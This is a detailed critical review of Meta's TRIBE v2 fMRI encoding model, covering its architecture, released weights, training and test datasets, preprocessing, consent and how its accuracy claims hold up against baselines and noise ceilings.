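Fine-tuning adapts the model to someone whose brain it has not seen, using a small amount of that person's data. The obvious method is to give each new person a copy of the unseen-subject layer and continue training. The difficulty is the size of that layer. With one weight for every pair of input number and vertex, it has

$$1{,}152 \times 20{,}484 = 23{,}597{,}568$$

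weights, or about 23.6 million. The 25 training volunteers need about 590 million between them, which is manageable. The 695 people in the test data would need about 16.4 billion. Even the largest single test study, with 321 people, would need 7.6 billion.

Memory limits training. With 32-bit numbers, training usually takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the computer stores each weight along with its latest adjustment and two running averages. For the 321-person study, that comes to roughly 121 gigabytes, more than the 32 gigabytes on a V100 GPU.

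d'Ascoli and colleagues therefore split the layer into a shared part and a smaller personal part. A standard technique called singular value decomposition approximates the large table of weights $L$ as a product of three smaller ones:

$$L \approx U S V^{\top}$$

The product $S V^{\top}$, which is shared by everyone, reduces the transformer's 1,152 numbers to 128. Each person has their own $U$, which converts those 128 numbers into predicted activity at each vertex. $U$ has $128 \times 20{,}484$ weights, or about 2.6 million, one-ninth of the original number. The 321-person study now needs about 840 million person-specific weights and 13 gigabytes of memory.

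This saving limits each person's predicted maps to mixtures of 128 patterns. The patterns can differ between people, but the maps lose fine details that do not fit them.

All the new people start from the same approximation, so the model makes identical predictions for them before fine-tuning. The researchers then fine-tune it with one pass through half of each person's recordings, using at most an hour. An hour contains only 36 windows of 100 seconds, which is very little data for 2.6 million weights, so the starting point matters a great deal. The pass also adjusts the transformer and the projectors, so fine-tuning on a new study produces a new version of the whole model.

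In *RABBiT*, Moussa and Toneva (2026) criticise this approach as inefficient when there are many people or a detailed brain map. Their model predicts responses to speech, and it represents each brain region's activity as the sum of a shared component and a personal deviation. The shared component uses up to 100 patterns per region and the deviation only 15. To adapt the model to a new person, they train only the deviation. Each vertex then needs about 15 personal weights, compared with 128 in TRIBE v2's fine-tuning and 1,152 in its full output layers. However, their method can capture fewer kinds of individual difference.

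### Does the public model match the paper?

The public files differ from the paper in several ways. Most of the differences are small, but two limit what outside researchers can do.

| | Paper | Released files |
|---|---|---|
| Width of text embedding | 2,048 | 3,072 |
| Width of video embedding | 1,280 | 1,408 |
| Projectors | Linear, then normalisation | Linear only |
| Added numbers identifying the person | Yes | No |
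| Layer between transformer and output | None | One, shared, 2,048 wide |
| Windows per training step | 16 | 8 |
| Early stopping | Yes | Off, but keeps the best version |
| Output layers | 25 people and the unseen subject | Unseen subject only |
| Locations predicted | 20,484 vertices and 8,802 voxels | 20,484 vertices |

The embedding widths in the paper are probably mistakes. The 2,048 figure is the width of Llama-3.2-1B, but the paper and the settings file both specify the larger 3B version. The released code also uses the Adam optimiser rather than AdamW, but the two are identical when the weight decay setting is zero, as it is here.

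The Rust version is good evidence for how the released model works, because its predictions match those of Meta's code to within about a millionth. However, its documentation on Docs.rs wrongly lists three layer groups per stream. The dimensions stored with the converted weights on Hugging Face show two.

The extra shared layer gives each output layer 2,048 × 20,484 weights, or about 42 million, which is more than the paper implies. It doesn't increase the variety of brain maps the model can produce, because there is no nonlinear step between the two layers and their output still depends on the same 1,152 numbers.

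The size of the file on Hugging Face confirms that it holds just one output layer. The projectors have about 4 million weights, the transformer 127 million, the position markers 1 million, the extra shared layer 2 million and one output layer 42 million, for a total of about 177 million. At four bytes each, these weights take up about 709 million bytes, and the file is 708,856,138 bytes. A second output layer would have added another 168 million bytes.

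Meta did not publish the personal layers for its 25 training volunteers, so researchers can use only the unseen-subject layer unless they have brain recordings to fit another. This helps explain TRIBE v2's low score on the contest films, because the download did not include the personal layers for the four contest volunteers.

The public weights also do not cover deeper parts of the brain, such as the amygdala and the hippocampus, so they cannot support claims about those regions. Meta's code on GitHub has separate training scripts for the cortex and the subcortical regions, and the released file comes from cortical training. According to Docs.rs, subcortical predictions need a separate set of weights. An independent developer, Fernandez, trained and shared a replacement, *TRIBE v2 Subcortical Head (Lahner)*, using one of the four training datasets, which consists of short video clips. Fernandez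 cautions that it is tuned to that dataset's volunteers and to short-form media.

### The "70x" resolution claim

Meta's claim of a 70-fold increase over similar models is consistent only with the 70,000 voxels The Decoder reported, and neither the model in the paper nor the released one has that many outputs. The 29-fold increase over the first TRIBE includes the subcortical voxels. The public model predicts responses only in the cortex, so its increase is about 20-fold.

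The claim also depends on what counts as a similar model. TRIBE v2 is much more detailed than the contest entries, which all predicted 1,000 parcels. But researchers were fitting encoding models to individual voxels long before TRIBE v2, and Moussa and Toneva have since used a cortical map with four times as many points as TRIBE v2.

Some of the locations where TRIBE v2 predicts a response contain no neurons. Documentation from Brain Encoding Response Generator indicates that the cortical map includes points on the medial wall, where the two hemispheres join and there is no cortex. The 8,802 deeper voxels include some in the lateral ventricles, which are fluid-filled cavities.

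To get the training signal at each vertex, d'Ascoli and colleagues sampled the scan within a ball of 3-millimetre radius, so neighbouring vertices can share some of the same voxels. They also resampled every recording to one value per second, but the scanner in the largest training dataset recorded one every 1.49 seconds, so some of the apparent detail in time comes from interpolation.

The model cannot vary all its vertices independently. Every map it predicts is a constant background plus a weighted combination of at most 1,152 patterns, only slightly more than the 1,000 parcels of the first version.

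## Whose brain recordings was it trained and tested on?

d'Ascoli and colleagues trained TRIBE v2 on brain scans from 25 people and kept scans from another 695 for testing. The paper's headline figures of 720 people and 1,117.7 hours of fMRI cover both groups. The training group contributed 451.6 hours and the test group 666.1.

Meta's announcement doesn't mention this split, and press accounts such as Heise's put everyone in the training group. So does The Transmitter's *AI can’t solve the brain without data that fit together*, an opinion essay about data standards in neuroscience. These accounts overstate the number of people in the training data by a factor of almost 30, and the hours of recordings by a factor of about 2.5.

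The 451.6 hours also include the films and stories that the researchers set aside for validation, so the model learned from somewhat less. The researchers also fine-tuned the model on some of the test group's scans, but they ran the zero-shot tests on the model before fine-tuning.

### The eight datasets

d'Ascoli and colleagues collected no scans of their own for training or testing. They combined eight existing datasets.

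| Dataset | Use | People | Hours of fMRI | What people watched or heard | Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtois NeuroMod | Training | 4 | 268.7 | *Friends*, three feature films and a nature documentary | 3 tesla |
| BOLD Moments | Training | 10 | 61.9 | Three-second video clips | 3 tesla |
| LeBel 2023 | Training | 8 | 85.8 | True stories from podcasts | 3 tesla |
| Wen 2017 | Training | 3 | 35.2 | Short silent video clips | 3 tesla |
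| Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database (NNDb) | Testing | 86 | 160.6 | One of ten full-length films | 1.5 tesla |
| Le Petit Prince | Testing | 112 | 180.2 | *The Little Prince* as an audiobook | 3 tesla |
| Narratives | Testing | 321 | 146.6 | Spoken stories | 3 tesla |
| Human Connectome Project | Testing | 176 | 178.7 | Film clips | 7 tesla |

Seven people account for roughly 70 per cent of all the training hours. Four of them are Courtois NeuroMod volunteers, who contributed about 67 hours each and whose scans also trained the first TRIBE. Courtois NeuroMod scanned six people but had not released recordings from the other two when d'Ascoli and colleagues wrote their paper. The other three of the seven are from *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models*, by LeBel, Wagner and colleagues (2023). The researchers played 27 stories to eight people and another 57 to these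 three, who supplied about 60 per cent of that dataset as a result.

The training video is even less varied than it appears from the paper's figures. d'Ascoli and colleagues list 100.7 hours, including 33.2 hours from BOLD Moments, which Lahner, Dwivedi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Modeling short visual events through the BOLD moments video fMRI dataset*. But BOLD Moments has only 1,102 three-second clips, or 55 minutes of video. The 33.2 hours seem to include every viewing by all ten people. If each clip is counted once, the training set has about 68 hours of video, and more than 90 per cent of it is *Friends* and the four other Courtois NeuroMod titles.

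The Wen 2017 recordings also include many repeat viewings. *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models* describes what appears to be the same dataset, in which three volunteers watched 2.4 hours of clips twice and another 40 minutes ten times. They therefore spent more than half of their scanning time watching the same 40 minutes.

Meta's announcement lists images and text among the media that volunteers saw, but none of the training datasets used isolated still images, as *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026) points out. To get predictions for photographs, that study had to turn each one into a motionless three-second video, and it warns that this is far from anything in the model's training data. d'Ascoli and colleagues did the same when they compared the model with a separate dataset, Individual Brain Charting. The "text" in the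 training data is a transcript of speech that volunteers heard, not something they read.

The paper's descriptions of the test data contain a few errors. It lists the NNDb scanner as 3 tesla, but *A naturalistic neuroimaging database for understanding the brain using ecological stimuli* (Aliko, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports a 1.5-tesla machine, which gives a weaker signal. For the Human Connectome Project, the paper gives 176 participants in one place and 167 in another. The figure of 176 is almost certainly right, because the total of 695 depends on it and *Idiosyncratic patterns of interhemispheric connectivity in the face and scene networks* also reports 176.

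*Stimulus Selection Influences Prediction of Individual Phenotypes in Naturalistic Conditions* reports that these participants watched clips of one to four minutes, with 20 seconds of rest in between. The TRIBE v2 paper also describes them, incorrectly, as watching "a full movie". Because the clips are short, this dataset can't test how well the model predicts responses to a long plot. The earlier-named study counted 178 people with complete recordings, from only 90 families. Relatives' brains tend to be alike, so the sample provides less independent evidence than 178 unrelated people would.

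### Few people for many hours, or many people for one

Researchers call a dataset "deep" if it has many hours of recordings from each person and "wide" if it has a little data from each of many people. The training volunteers spent an average of 18 hours in the scanner, and the test volunteers spent just under one hour.

d'Ascoli and colleagues trained on the deep datasets because earlier research had found that encoding models learn better from them. They cite that finding rather than a comparison of their own, so it remains possible that adding some of the wide data would have improved TRIBE v2.

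LeBel and colleagues give evidence for the deep approach. They trained simple encoding models on increasing numbers of stories and found that predictions for each person improved, though the gains eventually levelled off. When they trained pairs of models on entirely different stories, the two models' weights became more alike as the number of stories grew, which suggests that the weights reflected the person's brain rather than the particular stories. The three people with the most accurate models also had the most repeatable responses, so deep datasets may appeal partly because their volunteers give unusually clean scans.

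Wide data suit testing because the researchers wanted to compare the model with a group response. Suppose that two people's scans at some location have a correlation of $\rho$, and that whatever they don't share is independent noise. The average of $n$ people's scans then has a correlation with the true shared response of

$$r_n = \sqrt{\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.1, this gives a maximum score of 0.63 for six people and 0.98 for 176, even for a perfect model of the shared response.

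NNDb's 86 participants were divided among ten films. Twenty watched *500 Days of Summer*, 18 watched *Citizenfour*, and only six watched each of the other eight. The group responses to those eight films are much noisier than those in the Human Connectome Project, so a lower score on these films wouldn't necessarily mean that the model predicts full-length films badly.

### How the researchers prepared the scans

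d'Ascoli and colleagues would have liked to process all the recordings with the same software. They couldn't, because some datasets lacked the necessary information or didn't follow the Brain Imaging Data Structure (BIDS), a standard way of organising scan files. For seven of the eight, they started from versions that the original teams had already aligned to a standard brain template.

UK Biobank, a large British health study, is not one of the eight datasets, and BIDS helped with only some of them, although an essay in The Transmitter credits both, along with the Human Connectome Project, with making TRIBE v2 possible. The essay reasonably warns that when laboratories collect and process data differently, a model can treat those differences as differences in the brain. Scores on different datasets also partly reflect how each team cleaned its scans.

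The researchers first put every brain on the same cortical map. They located the map's surface within each template, then sampled every scan at those positions. This treats everyone's cortex as if it folded like the template, so a vertex on the map may sometimes pick up signal from the wrong side of a fold, which blurs fine detail. A poor match is especially likely for Aliko and colleagues' scans, which use a template made from 27 scans of a single person. LeBel and colleagues had instead reconstructed each participant's cortex separately and corrected it by hand.

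The researchers then z-scored the recordings within each session by subtracting each vertex's average for that session and dividing by its standard deviation. This makes recordings from different scanners comparable and is why the model's output is in relative units. It also removes differences in average activity between sessions, so the model can't learn that one film keeps a region more active throughout than a film in another session.

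The scanners took images at different intervals, from one second for NNDb to two seconds for LeBel 2023. The researchers drew straight lines between successive values to get one value per second. With a two-second interval, every other value is therefore the average of its two neighbours. If the noise in successive images is independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the noise in that average has a variance of

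$$\frac{\sigma^2}{4} + \frac{\sigma^2}{4} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

So half the values are less noisy than the ones the scanner recorded, which probably raises scores slightly on these datasets for both TRIBE v2 and the linear baseline.

### Scanner drift

The most important step for the scores was detrending, which removed slow drifts that had remained in the contest data. An fMRI signal can drift over many minutes for reasons unrelated to the film, such as changes in the scanner or small head movements.

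d'Ascoli and colleagues found that TRIBE v2 could exploit this drift because it processes such long stretches of a film at once. The problem was most noticeable in Wen 2017 and LeBel 2023, where the drifts are large. Suppose that drift makes up 4 per cent of the variance in part of the frontal lobe, and that the model predicts the drift perfectly but knows nothing about how that region responds to the film. The correlation there would still be 0.2, close to the winning score in the 2025 contest. A brain map of such scores would show a region responding predictably to films when the model had only learned how scans change over time.

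To predict drift, the model needs some clue to how much of the session has passed. The researchers don't say what it used, but it could have used the text embeddings, because a word near the start of a story has only a few words of context before it, while later words have the full 1,024.

d'Ascoli and colleagues argue that the lower scores after detrending are a better guide to how useful the model will be, but they don't specify what kind of trend they removed. This matters because removing only a straight line would leave behind any drift that curves. LeBel and colleagues had used a stronger method on their own data, subtracting a smooth curve fitted over 120-second windows and cutting 20 seconds from each end of every scan. Nastase, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *The “Narratives” fMRI dataset for evaluating models of naturalistic language comprehension*, likewise filtered out changes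 slower than about two minutes. A strong filter has its own cost, since it would also remove a real response that builds slowly, such as growing suspense.

### Who is missing

The recordings come mainly from healthy young adults. Aliko and colleagues excluded anyone with a history of psychiatric or neurological illness and anyone taking medication. Their participants were 18 to 58 years old, with an average age of 27. Nastase and colleagues recruited students and other adults around Princeton, whose average age was 22. Li, Bhattasali and colleagues (2022) report average ages of 19 to 24 across the three language groups in *Le Petit Prince multilingual naturalistic fMRI corpus*. The datasets therefore include few old people and no children. Aliko and colleagues and Li and colleagues also accepted only right-handed people, which leaves out left-handers, whose brains vary more in how they organise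 language.

d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that the model represents a "static, adult brain state" and say that they want to add development and disease. Until they do, there is little reason to trust its predictions for a child or for someone with dementia. Good test results can't settle the matter, because the same groups are missing from the test data.

Speech in the training data comes from American podcasts and English-language films and television, so the model learned language responses only to English. The test data add 35 Chinese speakers and 28 French speakers, who together make up 9 per cent of the test group. *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* uses a much broader sample, an open fMRI dataset of 86 people with 45 native languages from 12 language families. But they were all recruited from Boston and also spoke English,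 so the dataset covers languages better than it covers cultures.

About half of Aliko and colleagues' participants were Black, Asian or from another ethnic minority, and the group roughly matched the population of London. This makes the test data more ethnically diverse than a typical group of university students, but d'Ascoli and colleagues don't report separate results by ethnicity, age or sex.

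### What the volunteers agreed to

LeBel and colleagues' eight participants consented in writing to the research and to public sharing of their data. Aliko and colleagues' participants agreed in writing to take part and to share their anonymised data. Nastase and colleagues and Li and colleagues also report written consent, but they don't say in their descriptions of the participants whether it specifically covered data sharing. The Human Connectome Project's volunteers gave informed consent.

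None of these consent statements mentions AI training or use by a company. Most of the scans date from before models like TRIBE v2 existed, so few volunteers probably had this use in mind. Agreeing to public sharing still means accepting that strangers will use the data for new purposes, and Nastase and colleagues argue that such reuse has saved billions in public research funding.

LeBel 2023, Narratives and Le Petit Prince are all on OpenNeuro, a public archive for brain scans. Before sharing the data, the teams removed the face from each anatomical scan, because these scans can show what a person looks like. The functional recordings are still available separately for each volunteer, and LeBel 2023 also lists each volunteer's age and sex.

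The films and stories come with separate restrictions. Aliko and colleagues don't supply the films but list the DVD editions that other researchers can buy. Nastase and colleagues share their story recordings, which they intend for "non-profit, non-commercial scholarly use", mainly so that researchers can extract features from them. Meta's team used the stories in much that way and released the model under a non-commercial licence, but it's debatable whether research inside a company counts as non-profit scholarship.

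## How accurate is it for the people it was trained on?

TRIBE v2 predicts its 25 training volunteers' responses to new films and stories best in the parts of the cortex that process sights, sounds and language. It also beats a linear model that uses the same embeddings. D'Ascoli and colleagues don't report a noise ceiling, which is an estimate of how well a perfect model could score on recordings this noisy, so we don't know how close TRIBE v2 comes to the best possible prediction.

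### Where the predictions are accurate

d'Ascoli and colleagues compared the model's predictions with brain recordings from the people it was trained on, using films and stories left out of training. The best-predicted areas depended on what people watched or heard. For the podcast listeners in LeBel 2023, accuracy peaked in the temporal lobes, which process sound and speech. For people watching short clips in Wen 2017 and BOLD Moments, it peaked in visual cortex. The Courtois NeuroMod volunteers, who watched films and television with dialogue, showed both peaks, and the model did better than chance across most of their cortex.

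*Predicting Brain Responses To Natural Movies With Multimodal LLMs* reports a similar pattern for MedARC's purely linear model in the same four Courtois volunteers. The model's predictions were best in temporal areas that respond to speech and in visual areas that respond to people, places and actions, and weaker in the attention networks. The two models share some embeddings but have very different designs, so the pattern probably doesn't come from TRIBE's transformer.

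Meta's team charts the training volunteers' scores but gives no average in the text. The closest printed figure is 0.31, the first TRIBE's score on held-back sessions from the Courtois volunteers. TRIBE v2 probably scores lower for these volunteers, because the researchers now detrend the scans and predict single vertices, which are noisier than averages over large parcels.

The held-back material was also fairly similar to the training material. The researchers chose much of it at random, so for the Courtois volunteers it was probably mostly other episodes of *Friends*. The first TRIBE scored 0.32 on a new season of *Friends* but only 0.21 on six unfamiliar titles. The researchers also used the held-back material to decide when to stop training, so they kept whichever version of the model happened to fit it best. This probably raised the score only slightly, because there were at most 15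 versions to choose from.

The model can predict a vertex better than chance and still explain very little of its activity. d'Ascoli and colleagues compared each vertex's correlation with the correlations between pairs of random series. They kept only one value per minute because successive seconds of a scan resemble each other. Correlations between random series of $N$ values have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{N-1}$. A tenth of one Courtois volunteer's 67 hours is about 400 minutes, so the standard deviation would be about 0.05. At a single vertex, a correlation of about 0.08 would then pass the usual 5 per cent test, although it accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variance. Correcting for thousands of vertices would raise the threshold, but a map of above-chance vertices would still not show where the model predicts well.

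Activity at neighbouring vertices also tends to rise and fall together, so a model can score well throughout a region just by predicting the region's average. Moussa and Toneva checked their speech model for this by testing whether it predicted how vertices differed from that average. Meta's team reports no such check, so good scores on a map of 20,484 vertices don't show that the fine detail is right. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) points out that the original evaluation left out two well-established kinds of fine detail, the map of visual positions in early visual cortex and the map of pitch in auditory cortex.

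Below the cortex, correlations are two to three times lower and vary less between structures. The variance explained is the square of the correlation, so the model explains roughly four to nine times less of the signal there. d'Ascoli and colleagues don't explain the drop. Noise is a likely cause, since the scanner's receiver coils surround the head and pick up deep structures less clearly. Some of these structures, such as the putamen and pallidum, also play a large role in movement, and the volunteers were lying still. Without a noise ceiling, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the recordings and how much from the model.

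### The linear baseline

To find out what the transformer contributes, d'Ascoli and colleagues replaced it with a convolution, a set of learned weights that slides along the time axis. At each moment it takes a weighted sum over nine time steps, with the same five-second shift as TRIBE v2. For person $s$, the prediction is

$$\hat{y}_s(t) = L_s \sum_{k=1}^{9} C_k\, P\, x(t-k)$$

where $x$ is the embedding, with time already shifted, $P$ is the projector, $C_k$ holds the convolution's weights for step $k$, and $L_s$ is the person's output layer. The product $L_s C_k P$ is a single table of weights, so this is still the finite impulse response model that researchers have used for decades. What is new is that everyone shares $P$ and $C_k$.

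The linear baseline is a fairer comparison than an older encoding model would be. Researchers usually fitted older models to one person at a time, often with features they had designed by hand, so TRIBE v2 could have beaten them just by having better embeddings or more data. The baseline uses the same embeddings and recordings as TRIBE v2. It also trained for up to 30 passes through the data instead of 15, because it learned more slowly. The researchers also fitted it to each person separately and found that even a linear model benefits from training on many people.

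TRIBE v2 beat the baseline with $q < 0.0001$ in a paired t-test. This test takes the difference $d$ between the two models' scores for each person and computes

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average difference, $s_d$ its standard deviation and $n$ the number of people. The $q$-value is a significance level adjusted for running several tests. d'Ascoli and colleagues write that the result holds "across all datasets", but they probably pooled the volunteers. Wen 2017 has only three, and to reach this level on their own they would need a $t$ of about 100.

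The test shows that the advantage is consistent from person to person, but it doesn't show that the advantage is large. The paper's abstract mentions "several-fold improvements in accuracy", but the only multiples in the text are for people the model wasn't trained on.

The baseline may also have had too little context. Its nine steps cover about nine seconds at TRIBE v2's rate of one brain map per second, while the transformer can use 100 seconds. When the MedARC team widened the window of a linear model from nine steps to 45, or from 13 seconds to 67, its score rose from 0.282 to 0.304 on season six of *Friends* and from 0.230 to 0.252 on *Hidden Figures*. Some of that gain could come from slow drifts, which were still present in the contest data. But a single MedARC model with the wide window scored 0.203 on the six unfamiliar films, slightly more than the 0.196 that Gocke and colleagues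 report for a single TRIBE network. MedARC used five embedding models while TRIBE used three, so this doesn't show that the linear design is better.

d'Ascoli and colleagues attribute their gain to "deep nonlinear methods". Their comparison can't separate that explanation from the longer window. A linear model with a 100-second window, or a transformer limited to nine seconds, would help to settle it.

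### More hours from the same people

Accuracy also depends on how much data each person supplies. d'Ascoli and colleagues retrained the model on increasing amounts of the Courtois recordings and found that the score rose with the logarithm of the number of hours per person, with no plateau. If $h$ is the number of hours, then

$$\text{score}(h) = a + b \log_2 h$$

where $b$ is the gain from each doubling. The researchers conclude that the limit for predicting brain activity "is yet to be reached".

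Within the range tested, the model's accuracy rose with more hours of recordings per person, but each further gain of the same size takes more hours than the last. On the same trend, matching the gain between 8 and 64 hours would require a total of 512 hours per person. At two hours in the scanner a week, the extra 448 hours would take each volunteer more than four years. The gains must also level off eventually, because noise in the recordings limits how closely any prediction can correlate with them.

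d'Ascoli and colleagues saw no plateau in the same kind of curve for the first TRIBE, while Scotti and Tripathy thought the trend looked "sub-linear and plateauing". Both descriptions can fit a logarithmic curve, which flattens when plotted against hours but is straight when plotted against the logarithm of hours.

The Decoder compared the TRIBE v2 result to the scaling laws of large language models and took it as a sign that the model will keep improving as fMRI databases grow. The comparison is loose because those laws describe how error falls over many orders of magnitude of data, whereas this result comes from four people with at most about 67 hours of data each.

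More importantly, databases grow mostly by adding new people and new studies, and the experiment added neither. Adding people who watch the same material seems to help a little. Training on all four volunteers together raised the first TRIBE's score from 0.29 to 0.31, and MedARC's on *Friends* from 0.294 to 0.304.

Adding training data from a different study can make a model less accurate. Moussa and Toneva trained their speech model on about 234 hours of recordings from people watching *Friends*, then added about 63 hours from six of LeBel's podcast listeners. When they tested it on new people listening to four stories, the average correlation fell from 0.117 to 0.108, or about 8 per cent. The drop is surprising because podcast stories are more like the test material than a sitcom is. The model trained on both datasets did equally well on held-back *Friends* recordings, so too little training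 doesn't explain the drop. They suspect that differences between the datasets need more careful handling.

That model is much smaller than TRIBE v2 and uses only sound, so the result may not carry over. But d'Ascoli and colleagues don't report how well a version trained only on the Courtois data performs, so it isn't clear whether combining four datasets made TRIBE v2's predictions for those volunteers better or worse.

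### What each input adds

The researchers also retrained TRIBE v2 on the Courtois data without some of its inputs. As with the first version, text alone scored lowest, followed by audio and then video, and all three together scored highest.

This ranking partly reflects the choice of embedding models. MedARC used a different audio model, Whisper, and extracted the text and video embeddings differently. On season six of *Friends*, text alone did as well as video alone. MedARC also removed each embedding model in turn from its full set of five, which had scored 0.304.

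| Embedding model | Score alone | Loss when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (text) | 0.230 | 0.014 |
| V-JEPA 2 (video) | 0.229 | 0.006 |
| Whisper (audio) | 0.173 | 0.001 |

Text was the hardest input to replace, even though two of the remaining models also process language. An input that scores low on its own can still contribute substantially to the combination.

In TRIBE v2, audio gives the best predictions around auditory cortex, and video does best in the occipital and parietal lobes, towards the back of the brain. Text does best in language areas and much of the prefrontal cortex.

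Combining the inputs helps most near the junction of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes, where the full model scores up to 50 per cent higher than the best single-input model. The gain in prefrontal cortex is smaller. These gains are relative, so the absolute change may be modest. For example, a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 is a 50 per cent gain.

d'Ascoli and colleagues illustrate the overlap between inputs with a colour-coded brain map. At each point, the amount of red shows how well the text-only model predicts the signal, green shows the audio-only model and blue the video-only model. Where two of them do well, the colours mix: text and audio make yellow, video and audio make cyan, and text and video make magenta. The upper temporal lobe is partly yellow, while parts of visual cortex and the hippocampus are cyan. The researchers adjusted the saturation to make the colours easier to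 see, so a vivid colour doesn't necessarily mean an accurate prediction.

They write that the mixing "quantifies multisensory integration", meaning the way the brain combines information from different senses. That goes too far, because the inputs are themselves related. The text is a transcript of the soundtrack, so an area that responds only to speech sounds could easily appear yellow. The same can happen with pictures and sound. Suppose that a brain area's activity $y$ depends only on the sound $a$, and that the picture $v$ tends to change along with the sound. Then

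$$\text{corr}(v, y) = \text{corr}(v, a) \times \text{corr}(a, y)$$

If both correlations on the right are 0.5, the video-only model can still reach 0.25 in an area that doesn't respond to pictures at all.

A gain from combining inputs is better evidence that a brain area combines them, since it shows that each input contains something useful that the other lacks. But a vertex reflects the activity of many thousands of neurons. If some respond only to sound and others only to pictures, a model with both inputs will predict their total activity better, even though no neuron combines the two. The gain could also come from imperfect embeddings. For example, an area might respond whenever a person appears, and the model may detect people more reliably from a face and a voice together.

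A direct test would be to present the sound alone, the picture alone and both together, then check whether the response to both differs from the sum of the separate responses. Another is to compare responses to matching and mismatched sounds and pictures. Films rarely separate the senses like this, so the maps are more useful for choosing which brain areas to test than for replacing the experiment.

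### The missing noise ceiling

*Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ceiling depends on how much of the recorded signal the film reliably evokes. Averaging scans raises the ceiling, whether they come from one person's repeat viewings or from different people. If the reliable signal makes up a tenth of the variance, the ceiling is 0.32 for one viewing and 0.73 for the average of ten. A score of 0.2 would be respectable in the first case but poor in the second. TRIBE v2's scores are therefore hard to compare between brain areas or datasets without a ceiling for each.

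d'Ascoli and colleagues had suitable data for an estimate. The BOLD Moments volunteers saw each test clip ten times, and the researchers had already used the Courtois volunteers' second viewings of two titles to estimate a ceiling for the first TRIBE. That model reached 0.54 of it on average and came close to it in auditory and language areas. If TRIBE v2 is also near the ceiling there, more data can't improve it much in those areas.

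Even the earlier estimate is rough. d'Ascoli and colleagues calculated the ceiling as $\sqrt{2\rho/(1+\rho)}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two viewings. This formula is right for predicting the average of both viewings, but the ceiling for a single viewing is only $\sqrt{\rho}$. They don't say which they scored. If they scored single viewings and $\rho$ were 0.2, the ceiling would be 0.45 instead of 0.58, and the 0.54 should have been about 0.70.

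The estimated ceiling may also be too low, which could make the model look better than it is. People may respond differently to a film they have already seen, and Maier and colleagues show that such differences lower the estimate. Two viewings also provide little data. *AVID* (2026), which introduces an fMRI dataset on mental imagery, treats its own two-viewing estimates as rough checks of repeatability rather than precise limits.

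### A predicted signal in the ventricles

On d'Ascoli and colleagues' colour-coded map, parts of the lateral ventricles are yellow, which means the text-only and audio-only models both predict some of the signal there. The researchers cite this as an example of multisensory integration, alongside the upper temporal lobe, but don't comment on the fact that the ventricles are filled with fluid and contain no neurons.

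Some of the signal may come from neighbouring tissue. The ventricles border the thalamus and the caudate, so a small error in aligning someone's brain with the template could put a voxel on the wrong side of the boundary. The body's reactions to a film may also contribute. If a tense scene makes most viewers' hearts beat faster, the scanner may record a change at the same point in every viewing. Maier and colleagues note that such changes in heart rate or gaze count as part of the reliable signal, which a model could in principle predict. A noise ceiling can't separate these signals from neural activity, because it only measures whether a signal repeats.

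The problem is less serious for the main cortical results, because a change in heart rate would not make accuracy peak in the temporal lobes during a podcast and in visual cortex during a silent video. It is more serious for the deeper structures, where the scores are low and fairly uniform, as they would be if part of the signal came from the body as a whole. The fluid-filled ventricles could serve as a control. If the model predicts the amygdala or hippocampus no better than it predicts the nearby ventricles, its scores for those two structures are weak evidence that it has captured any neural activity there.

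## Does it match the typical brain response better than a real scan?

TRIBE v2's predictions usually match the typical brain response better than a real scan does, mainly because one person's fMRI scan is a very noisy measure of how people respond on average. d'Ascoli and colleagues tested the model on the four datasets they had left out of training, two of speech and two of film. In all four, its zero-shot prediction correlated more strongly with the group response than most individuals' scans did.

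The model's advantage over individual scans was largest for the Human Connectome Project, where people watched film clips in a 7-tesla scanner. Its correlation with the group response was near 0.4, about twice the median individual's.

### How the test works

In this test, the model received no brain data from the new volunteers and no further training. The researchers gave it each film or story and took one prediction from the unseen-subject layer. They averaged the scans of everyone who saw or heard that film or story and correlated the average with the prediction.

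Each person's score is the correlation between their scan and the average scan of everyone else in the group. The claim is that the model scores higher than most of these people.

Leaving the person out of the average lowers the correlation substantially in small groups. Suppose six people watch a film, as with most films in the Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database, and 4 per cent of the variance in each scan is a response they all share. A typical scan would then have a correlation of about 0.08 with the average of the other five. If the average also included the scan itself, the correlation would be about 0.45, because the average would contain some of the scan's own noise. The paper's main text refers only to "the group response", but according to a figure caption, each person is compared with the rest of the cohort.

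The model still has a slight advantage because its score uses the average of the whole group, which includes one more person and is therefore a little less noisy. In the example, this raises the model's score relative to an individual's by about 8 per cent. In a group of 176, the effect is negligible.

### Results for speech and film

The model scored higher than most individuals on two speech datasets, Narratives and *Le Petit Prince*, and two film datasets, the Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database and the Human Connectome Project. In the text, d'Ascoli and colleagues give a number only for the Human Connectome Project.

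Meta's researchers attribute the wide gap in this dataset to the quality of its data, which come from the strongest scanner and include the most repetitions of each stimulus. The size of the group probably matters more than the scanner, since a stronger magnet also gives cleaner scans of the individuals the model is compared with. Averaging 176 people leaves little noise in the group response. This raises the model's score and the individuals' scores by a similar proportion, which widens the gap between them.

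Moussa and Toneva independently checked the speech results by running the released TRIBE v2 on seven stories from Narratives and on the English version of *Le Petit Prince*. For the Narratives stories where they measured the model's correlation with the group response across the whole cortex, it fell within the range Meta's team had reported.

However, their own speech model, which is about 80 times smaller, predicted the group response better in language areas overall. Its advantage was largest in auditory cortex and the language areas of the temporal lobe. The two models did about equally well in frontal language areas, and TRIBE v2 did better in the precuneus and posterior cingulate, which lie towards the back of the brain near the midline. Moussa and Toneva report an average lead across language areas of 0.10 for one Narratives story and 0.12 for one section of *Le Petit Prince*. Shifting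 the timing by one scan in either direction did not remove the lead.

The comparison may understate what TRIBE v2 can do. The model was built for three kinds of input, but it received no video here. The researchers also gave it the audio in chunks of about 62 seconds, although it was trained on 100-second windows. Even so, the result suggests that predicting a group's response to speech does not require a model as large as Meta's.

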